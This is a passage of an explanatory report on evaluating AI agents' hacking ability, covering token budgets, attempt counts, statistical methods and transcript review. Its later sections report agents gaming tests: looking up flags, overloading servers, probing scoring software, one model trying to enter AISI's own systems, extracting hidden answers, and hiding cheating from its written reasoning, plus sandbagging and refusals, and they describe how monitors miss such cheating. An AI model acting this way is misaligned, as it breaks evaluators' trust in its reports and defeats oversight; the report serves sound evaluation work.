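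In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied longer attempts, of up to 100 million tokens. They gave four agents 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, and rated the solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, restarting to make ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best is worth 400 points. Each of eleven independent attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats the other one with odds of 10 to 1.

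At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget by continuing the same attempt. As attempts grew longer, the gains fell below that level, and starting again became better. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and ten short sessions by 355 points.

None of these problems involved hacking, and all of them gave credit for partial improvements, which a CTF does not. Still, both studies suggest that testers should make each attempt long enough for the model to finish the task before they use tokens on repeats. Testers don't know how long that is for a range that no model has completed.

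### From tokens to days

The total work in a test is the number of tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt. Testers with enough access to the model can run separate attempts in parallel, but the steps within each attempt have to run in order because the agent must see the result of one command before it chooses the next.

If an agent uses 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The table applies the same speed to other tests and assumes that every attempt uses its full budget, although successful CTF attempts end earlier.

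| Test | Total tokens | One attempt at a time | All attempts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 CTFs, five attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt | 17.75 billion | 205 days | 14 hours |
| One range attempt, 100 million tokens | 100 million | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Ten range attempts, 100 million tokens each | 1 billion | 12 days | 28 hours |
| One attempt of a billion tokens | 1 billion | 12 days | 12 days |

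The last row is plausible. AISI cites a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch.

The assumed speed is realistic too. In one of the software benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that agents had used about 0.93 million tokens after 10 minutes and 7.3 million after 3.3 hours. That is roughly 600 to 1,550 tokens a second, so 100 million tokens would take 18 to 45 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens and took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, which implies about 1,300 tokens a second.

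An agent can use up its token budget faster than a model can write, because its input at every turn includes the conversation so far, and a budget that covers everything it reads counts the same text many times. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark for the hardware that runs AI agents, describes how systems make this rereading quick by keeping earlier turns in a cache and processing only the new tokens. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and each turn takes 100 seconds, including the wait for a scan or a program to finish, the agent uses an average of 1,000 tokens of its budget a second.

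Limits on access can delay testing more than the model's speed does. Outside testers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If the cap were 10,000 tokens a second, only ten attempts could run at once, and the CTFs in the table would take up to 20 days instead of 14 hours. A developer could remove this delay by raising the cap, but a 100-million-token attempt would still take at least about a day at these speeds.

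Faster models would reduce the computing each attempt needs. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. But testers want to find out where a model fails, and failed attempts run until the budget is used up. These attempts get longer as the tasks get longer.

Money is less of a problem for a single attempt. In the March study, an attempt with AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, 355 attempts cost about $3,550. The total grows with the number of tasks, repeats and models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one public leaderboard for agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, and that the cost of running a single benchmark varied by a factor of about 10,000.

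### Scaffolds, tools and retries

Tokens help only if the agent can use them well, and the rest of elicitation is meant to help it do so. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists the main techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into parts, or give it internet access. They can also generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing in training would have.

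McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on the non-cyber benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points. On one set of expert questions, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it did not. CTF agents get this feedback whenever they submit a flag. Real attackers often get it too, because they can see whether they have gained access.

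AISI's protocol is a checklist that makes such experiments easier to compare and reproduce. Researchers set a baseline, decide in advance how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They fix obvious failures, such as an agent that can't use its tools, and report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't. They also have to avoid data leakage, because a scaffold that a team tunes on the tasks it uses for the final score may improve results on those tasks but not on others. The checklist is sensible, but AISI's announcement gives no measurement of how much more ability testers find when they use it.

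METR adds that testers should tell agents their budget, since anyone would plan a day's work differently from a week's. This makes the curves harder to interpret, because an agent that expects 100 million tokens may spend the first 10 million exploring. Its progress at that point can understate what it would have done with a budget of 10 million. METR says it is unclear how large the effect is.

Elicitation also takes calendar time. Testers can build scaffolds before a model arrives, but AISI warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models, so some of the work has to happen during the testing window. In each round, testers run the agent, read what went wrong and change the setup before running it again. If each attempt takes 28 hours, three rounds take three and a half days, plus the time spent reading the results.

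### Finding the limit with fewer long runs

The easiest improvement is to publish the whole curve of results against budget, along with the maximum budget and the rules of the test. This needs no extra attempts, because a long run already contains the results for smaller budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues have shown that it works across seven benchmarks. It is not yet common practice. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit. A curve can show that the budget was too small, but not how much better the model would do with a larger one.

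AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. Testers could then stop without the risk of missing much. For AISI's CTFs, such a budget may be above 50 million tokens, since all ten models were still improving at that point. A plateau can also be misleading, because it may reflect a poor scaffold, and on a single long task the success rate can stay at zero until the agent has enough tokens to finish.

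Forecasting would save the most time. If testers could run agents for 5 million tokens and predict the result at 100 million, a 28-hour attempt would take less than an hour and a half. The logarithmic pattern from March suggests that testers could make this prediction by fitting a line to the results from short runs and extending it.

Such a line can be too high or too low. In the study by Liu and colleagues, agents improved quickly at first and then slowed down, so a forecast from the early results would have been too high. On The Last Ones, there were no completions below 30 million tokens, so a forecast from runs below that budget would have wrongly put the completion rate at zero. Counting completed steps might help, but only on ranges with a planned route.

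In March, AISI wrote that the field might need such forecasts, and in July it said it was developing methods for them. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes nothing later on forecasts or minimum budgets. AISI says its new tool stops repeating runs once an estimate is precise enough, which reduces the number of attempts but doesn't shorten each one. For now, testers who want to know what a model can do with 100 million tokens have to let it use that many.

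### What attackers can afford

Testers might not need such large budgets if attackers can't afford them either. Testers learn little about the risk from ordinary criminals when a success is extremely expensive. Irregular has proposed measuring the expected cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

Models often look more dangerous when testers measure the cost per success instead of the success rate alone. If an attempt costs $10 and works 1.7% of the time, a success costs about $590 on average. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that testers should treat a task as practically solved if the cost per success is manageable, even at a success rate that low. This depends on the attacker being able to keep trying, which is harder when a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

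Cost per success can also help testers choose a budget. On AISI and Irregular's difficult tasks, it fell at first as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded, and then rose, because agents spent tokens on attempts that were bound to fail. An attacker who wants to save money would choose a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success. But a government that wants one particular target may spend far more, so testing at that budget doesn't show the most that a model can do.

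Testers could also compare the cost of running an agent with the cost of human hackers. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. Beyond that budget, an attacker would do better to hire people, which would give testers a reason to stop. METR has not applied the measure to hacking. Its example is a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

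At current prices, few of the budgets in this section are too expensive to be realistic. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy every time at a median cost of $168. Even at the highest price in AISI's March study, $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Cost matters more for thresholds that concern people with few resources, and for those thresholds the results at low budgets are the relevant ones.

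Attackers also have more time than testers. A 28-hour attempt takes up much of a testing window of a few days, but someone with a year's access to the released model can start a new attempt every other day.

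## How many attempts a result needs

However long an attempt at a task runs, the next attempt at the same task may end differently. To produce each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a chat this changes a few words, but it can also change an agent's next command, which produces different output and leads to a different next step.

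*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in business software. On one task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, because each decision is another chance for two runs to diverge. An agent makes far more decisions in a cyber range than in a CTF.

Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but some variation remains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software repair tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points.

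Averages over many tasks hide most of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of one coding agent five times, and the overall score hardly changed (a mean of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9). But of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The model was mid-range and chosen to expose this variation, so others may be more consistent. Still, a tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular attack needs the result for that task rather than the average.

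### What ten attempts can show

Repeating a task narrows the range of true success rates that fit the results. Testers usually express that range as a 95% confidence interval. A model whose true success rate was at the lower end would match or beat the observed result only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would do as badly or worse only 2.5% of the time.

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, which gives about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap heavily, and if the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The three extra completions therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is stronger, though AISI had another reason to call it stronger, since it also completed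 Cooling Tower.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which means calculating in advance how many attempts a comparison needs. If the true success rates of two checkpoints were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the 84 attempts would use 8.4 billion tokens. The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

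*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, which rules out analysing ten attempts. That minimum seems too strict for range tests, because readers can see from even a wide interval that they shouldn't trust a bare "30%".

### Ruling out a rare success

The difference between a 0% and a 1% success rate should matter more to a developer deciding on a release than the difference between 30% and 60%, because an attacker can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. At the highest price in AISI's March study, a 100-million-token attempt costs $120, so a success would cost $12,000 on average.

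Suppose that a model fails every attempt. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound, because after a row of failures the only question is how high the rate could still be.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Tokens, at 100 million per attempt |
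|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 1 billion |
| 30 | 10% | 3 billion |
| 100 | 3% | 10 billion |
| 299 | 1% | 29.9 billion |

To find the number of attempts needed for a chosen rate, the tester rearranges the formula to n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). For a rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 attempts, all of them failures. These would cost up to about $36,000, which a government institute could afford. Finding the time may be harder, because 299 attempts at 28 hours each, run ten at a time, take 35 days.

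In its April results for The Last Ones, AISI gave three models ten attempts each with the full 100 million tokens and four others only five. A model that failed all five could still have had a success rate of 45%. Even ten attempts can easily be too few to reveal uncommon behaviour. In a separate challenge, AISI saw agents take unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. A sample of ten of those runs would include no such action about 40% of the time.

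The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that nothing in the setup prevents success. If a scaffold can't pass commands to a tool the agent needs, 299 failures show only that the agent fails with that scaffold.

### More tasks or more attempts

For a suite of many tasks, there are two sources of uncertainty. The model might have done better or worse on another attempt, and the suite might have contained other tasks. If a suite has T tasks with r attempts at each, and the tester wants to know how the model would do on similar tasks in general, then

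variance of the average score = B ÷ T + W ÷ (T × r)

where B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only the part with W.

Suppose a suite has 71 CTFs and a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the rest. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the score is 5.9 percentage points. Five attempts per task reduce it to 5.0, and more attempts can't reduce it below 4.7. Doubling the number of tasks reduces it to 4.2, even with one attempt per task.

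New tasks are more useful than repeats for estimating a general score, but they take people months to write, while repeats take only computing time. Repeats are also the only way to learn more about one particular cyber range. When testers compare two models on the same tasks, they can subtract the scores task by task, which removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

AISI accounts for both sources of uncertainty in its time horizons. It draws 1,000 random samples from its results, resampling the tasks and then the runs within each task, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The spread of these horizons gives the error band. This method understates the uncertainty when a model succeeds in every run of a task, because resampling five successes always gives five successes, even though five out of five is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

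AISI's staff have also built a more general method. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the success rate of every task and of the whole suite together. In a simple version, each task's success rate p follows

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = average level + this task's deviation

The deviations come from a bell curve whose spread the statistical model estimates from the data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If a task has had only two attempts, the statistical model pulls the estimate for that task towards the average of the other tasks. The estimate for a task with 50 attempts stays close to that task's own result. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

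HiBayES outputs a probability for every possible success rate, which suits decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues use a threshold of 25% correct answers as an example. If the tester looked only at the score, 24.9% would count as safe and 25.1% as dangerous, though the evidence is practically the same. With HiBayES, the tester can report the probability that the true rate is above 25%, and the developer can decide how much risk to accept.

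According to Luettgau and colleagues, the method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per group, where conventional methods need 20 to 30. It gains the extra precision by using results from other tasks. A single range with ten attempts has no similar tasks to pool with, and pooling it with short CTFs would require assuming that success on one predicts success on the other.

Results on agent tasks can also be harder to model statistically. Luettgau and colleagues tested AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and the models mostly passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A bell curve fits such results badly, so the researchers use a statistical model that allows success rates to cluster near 0 and 1. The choice of statistical model can greatly change the estimates. For SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, *Agent Evaluation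 Reliability* (2026) attributes between 21% and 77% of the variation to differences between tasks, depending on the method.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises HiBayES for relying on priors that carry no information. This is overstated, since Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors. The paper also fairly criticises HiBayES for not modelling the mix of tasks a system will face in use, though most test suites have the same problem.

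### Stopping once the estimate is precise

Testers normally fix the number of attempts in advance and give every task the same number. That wastes attempts on tasks where the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that decides during a test when to stop. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works:

1. The tester puts the tasks in random order and sorts them into groups, for example one group for each combination of model and difficulty level.
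2. The tool tracks uncertainty at two levels. For each task, it calculates a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from the repeated attempts. For each group, it uses a hierarchical model like those in HiBayES to combine the tasks.
3. Under the precision rule, sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of 5 percentage points, the estimate is precise to within 2.5 points either way. The tool can stop repeating one task or end the whole group.
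4. Under the stabilisation rule, sampling stops when more data no longer narrows the interval noticeably. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and not getting steeper.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, a guard makes both rules stricter. The tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, and the slope has to be five times flatter.
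6. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tried this in nine settings, which combined three types of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten attempts per task, or about 2,000 trials. He ran all of them and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials. The scores from the shortened tests differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by at most 2.2.

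The tasks were mathematics problems, knowledge questions and writing assignments from the public sets MATH, GPQA Diamond, MMLU and WritingBench. None involved hacking or long work by an agent. All had plenty of trials to cut, and both Pilditch and AISI say that a design with fewer trials to begin with would save less.

The nine settings didn't test the guard either, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch checked it on simulated data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without the guard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the guard, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

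In that simulation, however, the guard applied to estimates below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, it might not have prevented the early stop, because the early estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger it. Testers looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

### What optstop would save on a cyber range

On a range that testers attempt only ten times, optstop would save no attempts at these settings. After three successes in ten attempts, its interval is still more than 50 percentage points wide, and the target is 5. A model with a 30% success rate would need about 1,600 attempts to reach that target, and even a model that always succeeds would need nearly 60. The stabilisation rule doesn't help, because by default it uses the last 15 interval widths and ten attempts produce at most ten.

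For a model that never completes the range, Pilditch's formulas imply that optstop would stop after a little under 300 failures. That is almost the same as the 299 from the simple calculation, so the tool can't rule out a rare success in many fewer attempts.

The savings on CTFs may also be small. In Pilditch's tests with pass-or-fail scores, optstop ran for at least 318 trials before stopping, and in one setting it took 815. The protocol with 71 CTFs and five attempts at each has only 355 attempts in total. A tester could stop sooner by accepting a wider interval.

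The tool is more useful for large suites of short tasks, where it could free up computing power for the ranges. Pilditch also found that continuous scores needed far fewer trials, between 54 and 142, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. This is another reason to count completed steps on ranges that have a planned route, although the count doesn't measure how often the model would finish.

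### Choosing the most informative tasks

Testers can also save attempts by skipping tasks that would tell them little. A strong model will almost certainly pass a beginner's CTF, so its result hardly changes the estimate of the model's ability. Item response theory, which examiners developed for tests of people, makes this idea precise. In a common version,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. The curve has the same shape as the one for time horizons, with difficulty in place of human time. The information that a task gives about ability is a² × p × (1 − p), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance.

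An adaptive test chooses each task using an estimate of the model's ability. In *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), every model first answers ten questions, which give a rough estimate. The program then picks the remaining question that gives the most information about a model at that level, updates the estimate and repeats the process. According to Pilditch, the method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reduces the number of questions by up to 90%.

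To do this, the tester must already know each task's difficulty, which takes results from many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites one project that used the records of more than 5,000 models. No comparable records exist for a new cyber range that few models have attempted. If every model so far has failed a task, the data can't show whether the task is slightly too hard or far too hard. Testers can use Optstop on new suites because it doesn't require known task difficulties, and it leaves every task in the test.

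Adaptive selection is also a poor way to look for rare successes. A task with a 1% chance of success gives about 25 times less information about general ability than one with a 50% chance, if both distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker models. The program would skip the harder task in favour of tasks of medium difficulty, even if a capability threshold describes success on exactly that task.

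### Stopping at any time with a guaranteed error rate

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. A tester who checks after every attempt and stops when the result looks convincing is more likely to be misled by a lucky streak. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals recalculated after every result, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true success rate. This guarantee holds whenever the tester stops.

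Optstop controls how wide its interval is but doesn't guarantee how often the interval contains the true rate. Pilditch argues that a Bayesian estimate stays valid whatever the reason for stopping, provided the statistical model is right. But in one of his simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A tester who must guarantee an error rate to a regulator would do better with a confidence sequence.

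*CELEUS* (2026) uses a related tool, the e-process, which works like betting against a hypothesis. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a tester whose stake reaches 20 can reject the hypothesis and stop testing.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model completes a range at most 1% of the time. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 30 after each success and by about 0.71 after each failure. A success on either of the first two attempts takes the stake past 20, as do three successes in any order over ten attempts. The tester can therefore show with very few attempts that a model's success rate is above 1%.

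The opposite hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 1% of the time. The fastest possible bet against it multiplies the stake by 1 ÷ 0.99 after each failure and loses everything after a success. The stake takes 299 failures in a row to grow 20-fold, the same number of failures that a fixed plan requires. Sequential testing can show much sooner that a model is dangerous, but it can't reduce the number of failures needed to rule out a rare success.

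Stopping early can also slow testing, because a tester who waits for each result before deciding whether to continue can't run attempts in parallel. Ten range attempts can then take almost 12 days instead of 28 hours. When computing is plentiful and the release is close, testers can save time by running every attempt in parallel, though some will turn out to be unnecessary.

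## Cheating, leaked answers and the reading of transcripts

Repeating a test makes the score more precise, but it can't correct an error that affects every attempt. If the flag for a CTF is on a public website, an agent may find it there on every attempt, and a tester who looks only at the score will record a perfect result.

Leaked answers raise the score, whether the model read the solution during training or the agent looks it up during the test. CAISI points out that an agent can look up the solution even when the task is newer than the model. An agent can also raise its score by exploiting a fault in the test, for example by making the scoring software register a success without carrying out the intended attack.

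Other errors lower the score. Even a capable model fails a broken task. It may also refuse a task as too dangerous, or recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that relies on an inflated score may restrict a model that defenders could have used safely. If the score is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

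### How often agents find a shortcut

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search of the centre's old test records for successful cheating. On Cybench, agents had found the flag or a published solution online in at least 0.3% of attempts. Only OpenAI's o3 (once) and GPT-5 (three times) had done so.

The rate was much higher, at least 4.8%, on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Some tasks counted as solved once the server stopped responding, and several models overloaded it with traffic instead of using the flaw. Keeping tasks private, as CAISI does with some of them, doesn't prevent this kind of shortcut, because an agent can discover it during the test. The records covered 15 tasks, so a model that used such a loophole on every attempt at one of them would raise its average score by almost 7 percentage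 points.

Most attempts to cheat failed. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons guessed at a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct.

Looking up answers can affect scores more on other tests. NIST cites a case in which models' performance fell by about 15% without access to a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. Answers that a model learned in training are harder to detect, because the transcript contains no search. A reader may notice only that the agent reached the solution in suspiciously few steps.

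### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

AISI tested five models on tasks with a hidden flag, without prompting them to cheat. Another language model, which AISI calls a monitor, read each model's reasoning and actions and marked any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute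 tried to cheat* gives the same rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate is uncertain by 2 to 3 percentage points either way, and by more if cheating is concentrated in a few tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. All the rates are lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

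Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. NIST, by contrast, cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks in that research were deliberately impossible, so models could score only by cheating, and the more capable ones may simply have been better at finding a way to cheat.

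The rates count attempts to cheat, most of which may have gained the model nothing. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had succeeded and AISI had counted them all as successes, the model's score would have been at most 14.1 percentage points too high. AISI says that it reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, as far as it knows, no cheating has inflated those results. This is reassuring, but only about the shortcuts that its reviewers can recognise.

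Asking models about their cheating can't replace reading the transcripts. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes presented it as permitted. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence of cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no reasoning for the action in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

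### One model, three time horizons

When a tester finds cheating, someone has to decide how to score it. The result can depend heavily on that decision, as METR (2026) showed when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The model sometimes extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

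METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in three attempts, failing honestly in four and cheating in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester discards the attempts with cheating and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats in all ten attempts, the rate is 0% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success, while discarding those attempts leaves no data.

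Evaluators can discard the attempts in which a model cheated or count them as failures, and the right choice depends on what the model would have done without the shortcut. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of those attempts anyway, so discarding them overstates its ability. If it cheats because the shortcut is quicker, it might have solved the task honestly, so counting those attempts as failures could understate its ability. Evaluators can't tell from the scores which of these is true.

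METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and the wording of the prompts may affect how much the model cheats. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Its upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Even with the standard method, the upper limit is eight times the lower one.

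METR still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The outside test was meant to provide independent evidence, but METR's conclusion relied partly on evidence from the developer.

These were software tasks, but a cyber time horizon could fail in the same way. AISI's suite has only six long tasks, so cheating on two or three of them could make the horizon impossible to estimate, even if the model rarely cheated elsewhere. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. For a cyber range, the new attempts would take at least another day, plus the time to find and repair the fault.

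### How long reading takes

Testers find most of these problems only by reading transcripts. AISI reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its evaluations produce thousands of transcripts. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) note in *Transect* that the transcript of a long task can run to hundreds of pages.

Suppose a CTF transcript has 30 pages, a range transcript has 300 and an expert reads a page in two minutes. Reading the 355 attempts in the CTF protocol would take one person 355 hours, or about 44 eight-hour working days. Ten range attempts would take 100 hours, or 12.5 days. Several people can divide the work, but they need to know enough about hacking to tell an unusual solution from a forbidden one.

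Larger token budgets give reviewers more to read. A model uses much of its budget reprocessing earlier text, so the transcript is far shorter than the budget, but doubling the budget for a long attempt still roughly doubles the number of turns to read.

Reading a random sample of transcripts saves time but easily misses rare events. If 1% of attempts involve successful cheating, a reader who checks 50 transcripts has only about a 40% chance of seeing a case. It is better to choose transcripts by whether the attempt was scored as a success. A tester who suspects cheating should read the successful attempts first, because only those can have inflated the score. If the model completed a range three times out of ten, that leaves three transcripts to start with. If the tester instead suspects that the score is too low, the failures should come first.

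### What automated readers catch

Language models can do much of the first reading of transcripts. AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free tool that searches thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's scanners, small programs that each look for one kind of event, such as a refusal, a missing tool or a sign that the model recognised the test. Some scanners search for fixed phrases, while others ask a language model a question about the transcript.

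*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on Cybench, where some models scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read a few transcripts and saw agents refusing key steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. They found that searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, because models phrase them differently. They therefore wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

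Dubois and colleagues compared the scanner's answers with human labels for 400 samples. Its F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998 out of a maximum of 1; F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases. It chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. Testers should expect worse results for cheating, because refusals are relatively easy to recognise and a single researcher supplied the labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human readers for behaviours that are a matter of judgement, preferably readers who haven't seen the scanner's answers.

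Automated readers can be much less accurate on harder questions. An international exercise on testing agents covered hacking and, separately, the safety of agents' behaviour in other areas. In the second part, AISI and its partners found that language models used as judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for another, and were too lenient in most languages.

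CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI improved its automated transcript reader by giving it more information and combining ratings from several models. Each of three language models receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating. Each model then rates its confidence that each kind of cheating occurred, from 1 to 10, and lists the numbers of the relevant messages. If the average rating is at least 5, the system flags the transcript, and a person checks the cases in which cheating apparently succeeded.

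CAISI's transcript reader was considerably more reliable when it was given the intended solution, because flags in CTFs can be hidden in so many ways that an honest solution may look suspicious. Testers can't supply an intended solution for a range such as Zero Energy, which has no planned route. Long transcripts are also difficult, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Testers can split the transcript into parts, but then the transcript reader may miss cheating that is only apparent when two distant passages are read together. According to Dubois and colleagues, nobody has yet established how quickly accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

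Even an imperfect scanner saves a lot of work on short tasks. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, and that a scanner finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts. A person then has to read about 59 transcripts instead of 1,000, and one case of cheating goes unnoticed. On a range with ten attempts, the scanner saves much less work, because a single mistake can change the verdict and an expert will want to read every successful attempt anyway.

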